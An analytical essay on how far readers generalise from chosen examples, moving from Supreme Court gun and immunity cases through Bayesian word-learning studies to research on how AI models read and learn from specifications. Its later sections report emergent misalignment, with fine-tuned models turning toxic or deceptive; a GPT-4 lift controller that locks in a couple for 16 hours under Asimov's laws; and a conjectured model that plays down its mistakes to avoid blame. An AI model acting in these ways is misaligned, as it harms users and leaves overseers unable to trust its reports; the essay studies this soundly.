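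Barrett explained the second reason in terms of purpose. Louisiana's law applied to everyone on its face, but white landowners wanted workers, and freed people who could hunt for food had less need to work on plantations. Hawaii's law might have restricted guns in the same way, but Hawaii claimed no similar reason for it. Thomas and Gorsuch joined her on this point.

Jackson called the Black Codes racist and deplorable, but thought the majority had skipped the question of whether Louisiana had the power to require anyone to get consent before carrying a gun onto private land. If it didn't, she reasoned, its law violated the right to bear arms and judges should ignore it. If it did, but used that power to oppress Black people, the law violated their right to equal treatment but could still be evidence of how states were allowed to regulate guns. She cited a Union general who in 1866 proclaimed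 the right of all loyal inhabitants to bear arms, but denied that anyone had a right to go armed onto private land without consent.

This is also a dispute about generality, because a law's purpose can be described at different levels. The Louisiana legislators meant to stop people from hunting on land without permission in order to force freed people back to the plantations. Jackson described only the first aim, while Barrett included the second. I think Barrett had the stronger argument under the Court's own test, which asks why a legislature burdened gun owners. Calling the purpose "preventing poaching" leaves out most of what we know about it. But Jackson was right that the test needs to specify which bad motives disqualify a law, since many old laws had several.

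### What an officer could have known

The Court has been much more consistent about lawsuits against officials. Under qualified immunity, a police officer who violates someone's constitutional rights doesn't have to pay damages unless the right was already "clearly established". In *Ashcroft v. al-Kidd* (2011), Scalia reminded lower courts not to define established law at a high level of generality. An officer can't tell whether a particular search is unreasonable just from knowing that the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and officers should have fair notice before they have to pay.

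In *Wilson v. Layne* (1999), police officers brought a newspaper reporter and a photographer into a couple's home when they went to make an arrest. The Court held that this was unconstitutional, relying on the long-standing protection of the home, but that the officers didn't have to pay damages because no earlier decision had clearly forbidden bringing journalists along. It thus read its precedents broadly to decide what the Constitution forbids, and narrowly to decide what the officers should have known.

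This is consistent, since the questions are different. Fair notice also doesn't always require an earlier case with the same facts. In *Hope v. Pelzer* (2002), the Court denied immunity to Alabama prison guards who had handcuffed a prisoner to a hitching post in the sun for hours, because the cruelty was obvious enough to give them notice.

An AI developer could separate the questions in the same way. It might want its model to apply OpenAI's tobacco example to payday lenders. But it shouldn't blame a contractor who wrote a training answer lecturing a payday lender before anyone had said that the example covered payday lenders.

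### Do the justices pick the result first?

Siegel argues that the conservative justices use history to express their values while claiming that it restrains them. She cites Scalia's 2010 opinion, where he wrote that any plausible historical method would give the same answer on abortion, assisted suicide, gay sex and the death penalty, and she asks whether those predictable results were accidental or intended. She also cites the Court's 2024 decision on Donald Trump's immunity from prosecution, in which both sides had argued from history but the majority announced broad principles instead. She thinks the justices moved to a higher level of generality in *Rahimi* because disarming fewer domestic abusers would have discredited their method.

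The pattern is real, but it doesn't prove the motive. A justice who sincerely thinks that judges should protect only old rights will also reach conservative results on most of these subjects. Siegel's explanation of *Rahimi* also makes her charge harder to test, because if striking down a gun law shows the justices' preferences and upholding one shows them protecting their reputation, no vote in a gun case could count against it. The votes in *Wolford* suggest that the liberal justices also tend to choose levels of generality that suit them.

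Justice Brett Kavanaugh defended the historical method in *Rahimi*, arguing that history is far less subjective than policy. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, offers a more careful defence. It argues that judges have less room to differ over which concrete practices belong to a tradition than over what "liberty" requires in the abstract, but concedes that choosing a level of generality still involves some moral and political justification.

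*Hemani* supports this defence, because the justices had a historical record to check and reached the same result despite disagreeing about most things. *Wolford* shows the limits of the defence. The justices were arguing about a few statutes rather than liberty in general, but they still split exactly by the party of the president who had appointed them.

Siegel also argues that, whatever their motives, judges who present value judgments as facts about the past make it harder for the public to see and criticise what they are doing. That seems right, and some of the justices partly agree. Barrett wrote in a 2024 trademark case that a rule making tradition decisive "is itself a judge-made test". In *Wolford* she named the levels of generality she was rejecting and explained why, so readers can see where they disagree with her.

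### Who gains from a narrow reading?

No level has held steadily across these decisions. A narrow reading also doesn't consistently favour the government or the individual:

| Decision | What the Court described | Level it chose | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Glucksberg*, *Dobbs* | The right someone claimed | Narrower | The state |
| *Lawrence*, *Obergefell* | The right someone claimed | Broader | The person claiming it |
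| *Rahimi* | Old laws about bonds and menacing people with weapons | Broader | The government |
| *Hemani* | Old laws about habitual drunkards | Narrower | The gun owner |
| *Wolford* | Old laws about carrying guns on other people's land | Narrower | The gun owner |
| *al-Kidd* | Earlier rulings | Narrower | The official |

The Court has chosen levels of generality most consistently in qualified immunity cases, where it has a fairly definite purpose. Asking whether a reasonable officer would have known that an act was illegal gives some idea of how specific the earlier ruling had to be.

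The justices' purposes in the other cases conflict. Kennedy wanted to include people whom earlier generations had left out. In *Dobbs*, Alito wanted to leave abortion to voters, but in *Wolford* he wanted to protect a listed right from them. Each purpose supports a particular level of generality where it applies, but the justices disagree about which purpose should prevail, and even about which one a case involves. Jackson thought *Wolford* was about property and Alito thought it was about guns, which led to most of their disagreement about the poaching laws.

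## How much can a reader infer from one chosen example?

The justices in *Wolford* drew four lessons from the same few poaching laws, and no one could choose among them by logic alone. A child learning to talk has a similar problem. If her father points at a Dalmatian and says "dog", the word could mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals, yet children usually guess well. Psychologists explain such guesses with a mathematical model in which a learner considers how probable each reading is, as well as whether it fits the example. That probability depends heavily on how somebody chose the example.

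### Weighing three lessons

Suppose a narrow rule, a mid-level principle and a broad value all fit OpenAI's tobacco example. For illustration, say they cover 10, 100 and 1,000 possible requests, and each covers everything the one before it covers. Real lessons rarely nest this neatly.

Before she sees the example, the reader already finds some lessons more plausible than others. These starting probabilities are her priors. Let them be 0.05 for the narrow rule, since few authors would bother to write a rule for ten requests, 0.55 for the mid-level principle and 0.40 for the broad value. Bayes' rule turns them into posteriors, the probabilities she should hold after seeing the example:

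*posterior = (prior × likelihood) ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over all three lessons)*

The likelihood of a lesson is the probability of seeing this example if that lesson is the right one. Dividing by the sum makes the three posteriors add up to 1.

To work out the likelihoods, the reader needs to assume how the author chose the example. Suppose the author listed every request that the right lesson covers and drew one at random, which psychologists call strong sampling. The tobacco request then had a 1 in 10 chance of being drawn under the narrow rule, 1 in 100 under the principle and 1 in 1,000 under the value. The example therefore favours the lesson that covers the fewest requests, a result called the size principle. If the author draws *n* examples independently, the likelihood is (1/size)ⁿ, where size is the number of requests a lesson covers, so the smaller lesson's advantage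 multiplies with each example.

For one example, prior times likelihood is 0.05 × 1/10 = 0.005 for the rule, 0.55 × 1/100 = 0.0055 for the principle and 0.40 × 1/1,000 = 0.0004 for the value. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.0109, gives the posteriors. The last column repeats the calculation for three examples that all fall inside the narrow rule.

| Lesson | Requests covered | Prior | After one example | After three examples |
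|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow rule | 10 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Mid-level principle | 100 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Broad value | 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.04 | Almost 0 |

The second and third examples fit all the lessons, but they favour the narrow rule. If the mid-level principle were right, three examples drawn at random would all come from those ten requests only once in 1,000 tries.

### One Dalmatian or three

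People reason in roughly this way about new words. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) showed 22 students photographs of objects with made-up names and asked them to pick the other objects with the same name from 24 pictures. After seeing one Dalmatian called a "fep", for example, students typically picked the other Dalmatians and most of the other dogs. Averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles, they chose 96% of the objects of the same narrow kind, 76% of those that shared only the everyday category (other dogs) and 9% of those that shared only the broad one (other animals).

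After three Dalmatians, the figures were 95%, 16% and 1%. After three different animals, the students picked 87% of the objects that shared only the broad category.

Elimination doesn't easily explain the fall from 76% to 16%, since the extra Dalmatians fit the same meanings as the first one. Repetition doesn't explain it either. In another experiment, some three- and four-year-olds heard one object named three times, and others heard three similar objects named once each. Children who had seen one object extended the word to 40% of the objects that shared only its everyday category, compared with 6% for those who had seen three. By the same logic, an author who repeats the tobacco example in three places has still given only one example.

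Xu and Tenenbaum also tested the subset principle, a rule resembling footnote 6, in which a learner picks the smallest category that fits the examples. It predicts people's answers quite well after three examples. After a single Dalmatian, it allows only Dalmatians, but the students generalized well beyond them. A narrow reading can therefore be a reasonable conclusion from many random examples but a poor starting assumption.

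One team later reported that the effect vanished when the pictures appeared one at a time. In *Still Suspicious*, Lewis and Frank (2018) then ran 12 versions of the experiment with 600 people. They found a large effect whether the pictures appeared together or one at a time, as long as the single examples came first. When the sets of three came first, the effect disappeared or reversed. Lewis and Frank suggest that people who had already seen three Dalmatians didn't treat the next one as the only example.

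Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, reanalysed the data and argued that timing does have an effect of its own. He also built a rival model in which a learner forms one rough meaning and revises it only when necessary. This model also produces narrower readings after three examples, so the experiments are better evidence about what people conclude than about how they reach those conclusions. The effect of order is a reason for caution in applying these results to a specification, where a reader meets each example among many others.

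### Examples that nobody drew from the lesson

The size principle depends on the random draw. Suppose instead that a user who has never heard of the lesson sends a request, and the author only confirms that the lesson covers it. Psychologists call this weak sampling. The request would have arrived whichever lesson was right, so every lesson that covers it has the same likelihood. The posteriors therefore equal the priors of 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40. Even a hundred such requests would leave them unchanged if all of them fell inside the narrow rule.

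Xu and Tenenbaum describe a companion experiment that tested this. The experimenter named one object and offered children a sticker if they could point to two more of the same kind. The children chose objects that looked almost identical to the first, and the experimenter confirmed both. Another group of children saw essentially the same three examples, but the experimenter chose all of them. The children who had chosen two of the examples themselves extended the word to the whole everyday category, while the other group applied it more narrowly. Adults showed the same difference.

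Most people seem to hold a view between these extremes. Navarro, Dry and Lee found in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization* that most participants generalised as if some examples were random draws from the category and others were not, though the proportion varied a lot between individuals. Even a little belief in random drawing has a large effect. Suppose the 1,000 requests are all there are, and a reader gives only a 10% chance that the author drew the tobacco request from the lesson's own cases. Her posteriors are then about 0.27, 0.53 and 0.20, which makes the narrow rule more than five times as probable as it was.

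However, people don't apply the principle reliably. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed it more often when they knew that the examples came from strong sampling, but still not consistently.

### An author who wants to teach

Specification writers choose examples to teach the reader something. OpenAI, for instance, picks a few informative cases, often near a decision boundary. Neither assumption describes this process, because the requests are neither drawn at random nor taken as they arrive.

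Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, modelled this kind of choice. The teacher chooses each example with a probability proportional to how probable the learner would think the right lesson was after seeing it. The learner knows this and infers which lesson would have led a helpful teacher to choose the example she sees. Because each reasons about the other, the calculation repeats until the answers stop changing.

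They tested the model with a game in which a teacher sees a rectangle on a board and marks points inside or outside it to help a learner work out where it is. After adjusting for area, people placed 87% of their inside points in the corners and 97% of their outside points close to the edge. Learners who saw two inside points tended to draw rectangles with those points in the corners if they believed a teacher had chosen the points, but not if they had picked the points themselves.

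For the three lessons, this model favours the narrow rule even more than random drawing does. An author who meant the broad value could have ruled out the other two lessons by choosing one of the 900 requests that only the broad value covers. A reader who expects the author to choose that helpfully will take an example inside the narrow rule as a sign that the author meant nothing broader. One round of this reasoning raises the probability of the narrow rule from 0.46 to 0.61, and further rounds bring it to about 0.83.

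But this assumes that the author chose the example to show how far the lesson extends. OpenAI mainly wanted a difficult conflict and a clear stance on it, so the tobacco company is more like a point in a corner of the rectangle. If a tobacco founder gets a plan without having to justify herself, a baker surely does too. On this view, the example covers every lawful business less troubling than tobacco, which is far more than ten requests.

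One corner still doesn't determine a rectangle, and the example likewise shows roughly how harmful a lawful product can be, but not which tasks other than business plans the lesson covers. Corners are also good examples only if the learner can see exactly where they are. Shafto and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which the shapes were hard to tell apart and people taught with examples well away from the boundary. An author whose readers may miss small differences between requests should probably include some easy cases too.

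### What a disapproved answer and a distant example add

The disapproved answer in the tobacco example doesn't help a reader choose among the narrow rule, the mid-level principle and the broad value, because all three are supposed to forbid it. It does eliminate lessons that would permit it, such as "raise your ethical concerns before helping with a harmful product", just as a point outside the rectangle eliminates any rectangle that would contain it. In Xu and Tenenbaum's model, a negative example also eliminates every meaning that includes it, so if a Labrador isn't a fep, "fep" can't mean "dog". But both tobacco answers respond to the same request. To show which requests fall outside the lesson, the author has to use a different request, as OpenAI does with the forged doctor's signature.

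A reader can also rule out more interpretations when the disapproved answer is close to the approved one. OpenAI's disapproved answer both leaves out the plan and raises ethics, so a reader can't tell whether raising ethics is a fault by itself. If a complete plan with one ethical question at the end were marked as a violation, the reader would know that the question alone is a fault.

A second approved example from a distant subject does help readers infer the range of requests. If OpenAI added a plan for a payday lender, the narrow rule would no longer fit, and under random drawing the probability of the mid-level principle would rise to 0.99. If it added a persuasive essay for an unpopular opinion, only the broad value would still fit. An example rules out readings that don't fit it, however the author chose it, so an author who wants a broad reading can rely on this more safely than on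 readers' guesses about how she chose her examples. Even six-year-olds seem to understand this. In a study that Shafto and colleagues cite, children teaching a fact about dogs tended to choose dogs of different breeds over three of the same breed.

However, the examples have to differ in the right respect. Suppose an author gives business plans for a tobacco company, a casino and a fireworks shop. These show that the product can vary. But a reader who applies the size principle will also notice that all three are business plans, and will become more confident, perhaps contrary to the author's intention, that the lesson doesn't cover speeches or essays.

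### A reader with no preferences

All of these calculations start from priors, and a reader needs priors of some kind to generalize from examples. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell showed in 1980 that if a learner has no preference among hypotheses except that they fit the data, it can't classify any case it hasn't already seen.

For example, suppose there are four requests: the tobacco plan, the payday plan, the unpopular essay and the forged signature. If a lesson may cover any combination of them, there are 16 possible lessons, and eight include the tobacco plan. Of those eight, four also include the payday plan and four don't, and the split is the same for the essay and the forgery. If the learner then finds out that the lesson covers the payday plan, four lessons remain, and two of them include the forgery. However many requests the learner sees, the remaining lessons are evenly split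 on each unseen request.

Drawing examples at random doesn't settle how broadly to read them. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if every possible set of cases has the same prior probability, the size principle always favours the set containing exactly the examples seen.

Mitchell's result expresses in countable terms Tribe and Dorf's argument that consistency is too weak a test. It applies to narrow readers too, since a preference for narrow lessons is itself a bias. Some biases are still better than others. For example, a reader who treats payday loans as more like tobacco than like forgery clearly does better than one with no opinion.

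The model doesn't explain where good priors come from. In the word experiments, Xu and Tenenbaum built their list of possible meanings from the students' ratings of how similar the objects were. The model matched the adults' answers almost perfectly only after Xu and Tenenbaum made everyday categories such as "dog" ten times more probable. This adjustment wasn't needed to match the children's answers, which suggests that adults had learned a convention about how people use names. It isn't obvious what the everyday category would be for a lesson about moralising.

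Small changes in the priors can reverse the result. If the reader gives the narrow rule a prior of 0.20 instead of 0.05, and the mid-level principle 0.40 instead of 0.55, the narrow rule's probability after a single random example is 0.82 instead of 0.46. The number of requests each rule covers is also uncertain, because it depends on whether a plan for cigars counts as a different request from a plan for cigarettes. An author therefore can't calculate what readers will infer from one example without knowing their priors and how they count requests.

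## Do AI models read rules and examples narrowly or broadly?

How far readers extend an example depends on what they already find plausible. Researchers can't look that up directly for a language model, but they can give it rules or examples and see what it does in new cases. The results depend heavily on whether the model reads the text or is trained on it.

### Five judges and 56 rules

The most detailed study of how AI models read specifications covers rules, not worked examples. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) reworded 56 rules from an older Anthropic constitution as direct instructions, such as "Your response must minimize existential risks for humanity." Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether a chatbot's replies in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule.

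For 20 of the rules, the five judges were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. They split in 94% of conversations over a rule about recognising a right to equality, but in only 21% over a rule about respecting freedom of thought. These figures overstate how far apart the judges were, because a single dissenter counts as a split. If each judge independently gave the usual answer 87% of the time, all five would agree only about half the time.

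To see which way the models leaned, He and colleagues collected three verdicts from each: one with no advice about interpretation, one with a narrow instruction to apply the ordinary meaning of the words and not guess at their purpose, and one with a broad instruction to serve the rule's purpose even if that meant departing from the text. Where the narrow and broad instructions produced opposite verdicts, the verdict without advice usually matched the broad one. This held on average for all five models, though most leaned narrow on a few rules, including one about being ethical and avoiding racism.

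"Broad" here means reading for purpose, which isn't quite the same as reading at a high level of generality. A lasagne recipe does nothing to minimise existential risk, so it breaks the rule if the rule is read literally, but a reader who considers the rule's purpose will allow it. The broad reading demands less in this case. The study suggests that models consider the purpose of a rule, not that they stretch every rule to cover more.

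Reading rules for their purpose can also go badly wrong. Researchers put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift and gave it Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A passenger told GPT-4 about a deadly virus and a lockdown. When a couple later asked for the lobby, GPT-4 shut the doors and still refused to let them out after 16 hours of shouting and crying.

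### When the judges agree

He and colleagues' own figures suggest that disagreement between models is a poor measure of how ambiguous a rule is. They also gave one of the Qwen models 12 interpretive instructions, the narrow and broad ones plus ten adapted from a book Justice Scalia wrote with Bryan Garner. The five judges disagreed most about the equality rule, yet this model's verdicts on that rule varied least across these instructions. The judges were evidently disagreeing about something other than how narrowly or broadly to read the rule, perhaps whether it applies at all to a conversation that has nothing to do with equality.

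By contrast, the five judges mostly agreed on the rule about freedom of thought, although it was one of the rules on which the single model's verdict depended most on the instruction. So models can agree because they tend to read a rule the same way, even if the rule is open to several readings.

Telling all the judges to use the same interpretive strategy usually reduced their disagreement. The table gives the average disagreement on five contested rules, on a scale where 0 means unanimity, a four-to-one split scores 0.72 and a three-to-two split scores 0.97.

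| The response must... | No instruction | Narrow | Broad | Best of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |

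The broad instruction produced more agreement than the narrow one on three rules and less on the other two. A developer who wanted consistent verdicts would therefore have to choose an instruction for each rule, and even consistent verdicts might not be the ones she wanted.

Rewriting the rules worked even better. He and his colleagues trained a small model to make minor edits that would bring the 12 readings closer together, and disagreement over a rule about torture fell from 0.27 to 0.03. The original rule required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the new version only forbids promoting or condoning it. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions thought the new one kept the original meaning. But a lasagne recipe clearly satisfies the new rule and arguably breaks the old one, so disagreement fell at least partly because the new rule requires less.

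In another version of the experiment, a model revised each rule after seeing three conversations that had caused disagreement. It turned a rule about minimising long-term risks to humanity into a requirement that every response include an original song or rhyme promoting good behaviour, presumably because one of the conversations was about a song. The model generalised far too narrowly from its examples, but judges could easily apply the new rule consistently because nearly every response breaks it.

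Rewording a policy can change how a model applies it, even when the meaning stays the same. In a case from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), an AI agent had republished copyrighted health information. A DeepSeek model judged this safe in all three runs under the original policy, but unsafe under a version that differed only in style. Newer rules can also be ambiguous. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that set the values in specifications against each other, and found thousands of contradictions and ambiguities.

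### Examples in a prompt

No published study appears to vary the worked examples in a specification and measure how broadly a model generalizes from each one, though three studies from 2026 come fairly close.

In *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026), models turned help-desk requests into policies about who may use which computer systems. Adding one example to the prompt improved accuracy, but further examples didn't, and how abstract the examples were made no measurable difference. The researchers suspect that an example mainly shows the model what format to use.

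*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for criteria, such as those for judging humour. Models recovered a criterion hardly any better when researchers added examples that did and didn't meet it to its name and definition. Carefully chosen examples worked no better than arbitrary ones.

If specifications work the same way, a model that has the whole Model Spec in its input may use OpenAI's headings and rules to decide how broadly to read the tobacco example, and learn little from the example itself beyond what a good answer looks like. But OpenAI writes its examples to settle conflicts between principles, and a definition of humour doesn't involve such a conflict. A model might learn more from an example where the rules leave the answer open.

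*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) studies a setting closer to legal precedent. Models decided whether to approve requests under written rules, with similar past cases in the prompt. The recorded outcomes and the facts of those cases influenced the models in different ways, and by amounts that varied between models. Two models could therefore give the same precedent different weight under the same rules.

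### From bad code to bad conduct

Training on narrow examples can have much larger effects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the results, reporting that the models then gave toxic answers to general questions and that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model. This effect, called emergent misalignment, didn't appear when the training code was secure, or when the code was insecure but the request presented it as educational. The educational case shows that the code alone didn't determine what the models learned.

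By the size principle, a person who took these for random examples of bad behaviour would have drawn a narrower lesson, about code. Fine-tuning differs because it usually scores a model on its answers and not on the questions, as in the experiments in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). The model has to make the right answers probable given the questions, but its score doesn't depend on predicting that the questions will all be about one subject. This resembles weak sampling, which gives the narrower lesson no advantage. The outcome then depends on which lesson the model learns more easily.

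A model trained on bad medical advice can fit the data by learning to give harmful advice on any subject or only on medicine. Both solutions produce the same answers in training. But the narrower one needs an extra condition, and the data contain no good answers on other subjects from which the model could learn it. Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that models reach the general solution more easily, as measured by efficiency and stability.

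Zhang and colleagues trained models on risky financial advice and tried to get a narrower result by changing the schedule that controls how fast a model learns. No schedule produced a model that learned the advice equally well but behaved meaningfully better elsewhere. However, they didn't vary the data in this test, and the missing condition would have to come from the data.

Some of the broad effect may come from further training itself, whatever the examples contain. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on people's answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but the most upvoted ones caused some too. Good chemistry answers seem unlikely to teach malice, so further training of any kind probably undoes some of a model's earlier safety training.

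### How far does it spread?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is less mysterious than it sounds because it weakens as prompts get further from the fine-tuning data. They measured how far each of 822 prompts was from that data in the original model's internal representations, then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for "evilness". Across 12 combinations of model and data, the rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

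The correlation would be weaker for individual prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported results from each model's best-fitting layer. Still, a model that has learned from bad medical advice clearly doesn't become equally bad at everything.

Distance also depends on the format of the examples, not only their subject matter. In one data set, the model expresses unpopular tastes, such as "a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos". Li and colleagues rewrote such examples as code, so that the model instead writes a function that returns the sentence. Across the data sets they tried, the code versions caused about half as much misalignment as the conversational ones.

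Training a Qwen model on bad medical advice changed it internally in a similar way to training it on odd tastes (a similarity of 0.80). The change was less similar to the one from training on the same medical advice written as code (0.46). The model generalised across subjects more readily than across formats. A human reader of a specification would probably do the reverse, because they would recognise the same bad advice in any format.

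How broadly a model generalizes a lesson is also hard to measure with a single number. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 104 fine-tuned models and eight kinds of behaviour. The usual test of emergent misalignment, a set of eight questions, tracked the overall size of the change in behaviour well but left about 40% of the variation in specific behaviours unexplained. Models trained on one set of flawed mathematics scored zero for misalignment on the eight questions, even though they had become noticeably more deceptive.

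### Learning from the wrong feature

The examples in a specification describe good conduct, so experiments with harmless training data are more relevant to them. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with measured, defensible answers that leaned either right or left. The right-leaning answers also moved the model to the right on criminal justice and the environment, and the left-leaning ones moved it to the left. Fifty answers in the style of a human-resources consultant moved it left almost as much as the left-leaning economics answers did.

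Tone alone could have a large effect. Graham and colleagues wrote accurate answers about food safety, then rewrote them in the voice of a wellness magazine without changing the content. Training on the plain version made the model slightly less credulous about health. Training on the wellness version made it much more credulous, by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, and less willing to challenge users' delusions. This risk matters for OpenAI, which uses its approved answers partly to model tone. A model trained on the brisk tobacco answer could learn more from its tone than from its lack of moralising.

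Some of what the models learned was silly. After training on left-leaning economics, GPT-4.1 chose right over left in questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork, about 37% of the time instead of 45%. Its choices between east and west didn't shift in the same way, so Graham and colleagues suspect a shallow association with the word "left". Tribe and Dorf could trust any competent lawyer to reject a rule that fundamental rights begin with a vowel, but fine-tuning evidently doesn't always keep models from learning such superficial patterns.

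### Does a cautious rule teach self-protection?

Anthropic warns in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) that training Claude on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of who it is. For example, if Claude were taught to always recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic, even when this isn't in the person's interest, it might conclude, "I am the kind of entity that cares more about covering myself" than about meeting that person's needs.

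The evidence supports the general claim that narrow training can change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects, and Graham and colleagues' results show that this can happen even when the training data is harmless. The specific example is still a conjecture, because nobody seems to have trained a model on this rule and then looked for self-protective behaviour elsewhere. A model could also learn other lessons from the same training answers, such as trusting experts or keeping emotional conversations short.

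One could test this by asking the trained model whether code it wrote earlier had deleted a user's files. A model that had learned to avoid blame would play down its mistake, while one that had learned to trust experts would admit it and perhaps suggest a data-recovery firm. The experiment would also need a comparison model that had learned to recommend professional help only when it was useful.

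The effect might also be smaller in practice than in the experiments, most of which fine-tune a model only on the narrow data. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, while the right-leaning one stayed significantly shifted in only two of ten categories. Anthropic presumably trains Claude on many other conversations in which it does attend to what people need.

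Researchers disagree about whether such a lesson takes the form of a self-image. Graham and colleagues think their models partly infer an identity from the data. Li and colleagues reject the idea that emergent misalignment is a switch to an evil persona. They found that a fine-tuned model's evilness faded as inputs became less like the training data, but that it didn't fade when they prompted a model to play an evil persona. This is good evidence against a complete switch, but fine-tuning could still produce a persona that appears mainly on inputs similar to the training data. The question may not matter much to users, because if Claude started referring people to professionals for every tax form and flat tyre, that would be a problem whatever it had concluded about itself.

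### Why reading and training can give different levels

Graham and colleagues also put five of the training examples into a prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. On new economics questions, the prompt moved the original model nearly as far as fine-tuning did. On other subjects it usually moved the model much less, especially with the right-leaning examples. The same method didn't reproduce emergent misalignment from insecure code.

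On this evidence, models learn a narrower lesson from examples in a prompt than from fine-tuning. But the fine-tuned model went through 200 examples four times and the prompted model saw five, so some of the difference may come from the number of examples.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made a fairer comparison by giving a Gemini model largely the same material either in its prompt or through fine-tuning, and found nearly the opposite. They used made-up facts, such as that "femp are more dangerous than glon", and tested whether the model could infer that glon are less dangerous than femp. In one test, the model had to name fictional celebrities from their descriptions after learning facts that gave the name first. It was almost always right when the facts were in its prompt and almost always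 wrong after fine-tuning on them. The model also did better on simple syllogisms when the facts were in its prompt.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods on artificial languages with known grammars. Fine-tuning worked better on new strings from the language the model had learned, but the two did equally well on strings from outside it. So neither method consistently generalizes more broadly.

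These results may differ because the studies tested whether different things spread. Lampinen and colleagues tested deductions, which a model can make when the facts are in its prompt. Fine-tuning made particular answers more likely but didn't lead the model to make the deductions. The fine-tuned model kept choosing celebrity names it had seen as answers in training, whatever the question. Graham and colleagues tested leanings and manner, which affect how a model answers almost anything. A change to the weights that makes an economics answer sound more conservative can easily do the same to an answer about prisons.

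A worked example can teach a model both what to infer and what manner to adopt. A model is probably more likely to infer that the tobacco lesson also covers payday lenders if the example is in its prompt than if it was trained on the example. But the example's manner, which is confident and free of moral comment, may spread further through training. A developer who trains on the example could therefore get a model that omits useful warnings about medicines but still lectures payday lenders. This is a conjecture, since nobody has run this comparison on a specification.

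A model that reads the example can compare it with the heading above it and the nearby example of a forged signature. In ordinary fine-tuning, that context affects the result only if the developer includes it in the training data, for instance through model spec midtraining. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) use this method to teach models different values from identical demonstrations.

Lampinen and colleagues combined reading with fine-tuning. They had a model read the training data and write out what followed from it, then added these inferences to the training set. Fine-tuning on the larger set often did better than reading alone. A developer could do the same by having a model read the whole specification, work out what the tobacco example implies for lenders and speechwriters, and write training answers for those cases.

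### What a compliance score leaves out

OpenAI measures how well its models follow the Model Spec, but its test wasn't designed to show whether a model learned a narrow rule or a broad value from an example. Guo and Wolfe call the result a low-resolution view, since the test averages fewer than three prompts per clause. Most of the prompts are also simple everyday requests, where the narrow rule and the broad value are likely to lead to the same answer.

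In the haiku test, the developer insists on a single haiku "no matter what". A model that writes one haiku passes, but it may have learned that developers outrank users, that emphatic instructions outrank mild ones, or that shorter answers are safer. Finding out which it learned would require more prompts where these lessons would lead to different responses, such as one where the user is emphatic and the developer isn't.

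The same approach would work for the tobacco example. One could ask a model to write a payday lender's business plan, a tobacco executive's speech and a plan for a new cigarette brand, then check whether it moralises in the first two or adds a line about lung cancer to the third. Comparing its answers with those of a version that wasn't trained on the example would show which features the model had generalised.

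Guo and Wolfe also mention that comparing the grader's verdicts with and without the rubrics would show where it already interprets the Spec as OpenAI intended, but they leave this for future work. The comparison would test how a model reads the Spec rather than what it has learned from training on it.

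## Can authors control the lesson by explaining their examples?

A model can't learn from an author's reasons if they aren't in its training data. Researchers have tried having the model read about the reasons before it sees any examples, and have also tried writing the reasons into the example answers.

### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested the first remedy. Their method has four steps:

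1. Start with a base model, which has learned to predict ordinary text but not yet to act as an assistant.
2. Generate a large and varied set of documents that discuss the specification and the reasons behind it.
3. Train the base model on these documents in the same way as on ordinary text.
4. Fine-tune the result on demonstrations of the wanted behaviour.

The documents imitate material found online. The data released with *Model Spec Midtraining* include a made-up survey of the food preferences of Llama (Meta's AI assistant) and a review, supposedly by Llama, of an organic Monterey Jack cheese.

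Li and colleagues ran an experiment on ambiguous examples, using chat transcripts in which an assistant states preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. At least three lessons fit these transcripts. The assistant might value affordable things, or American things, or it might just like those cheeses. They wrote two specifications, one tracing the preferences to affordability and the other to American culture. They then trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, each on documents about a different specification, and fine-tuned both copies on the same transcripts.

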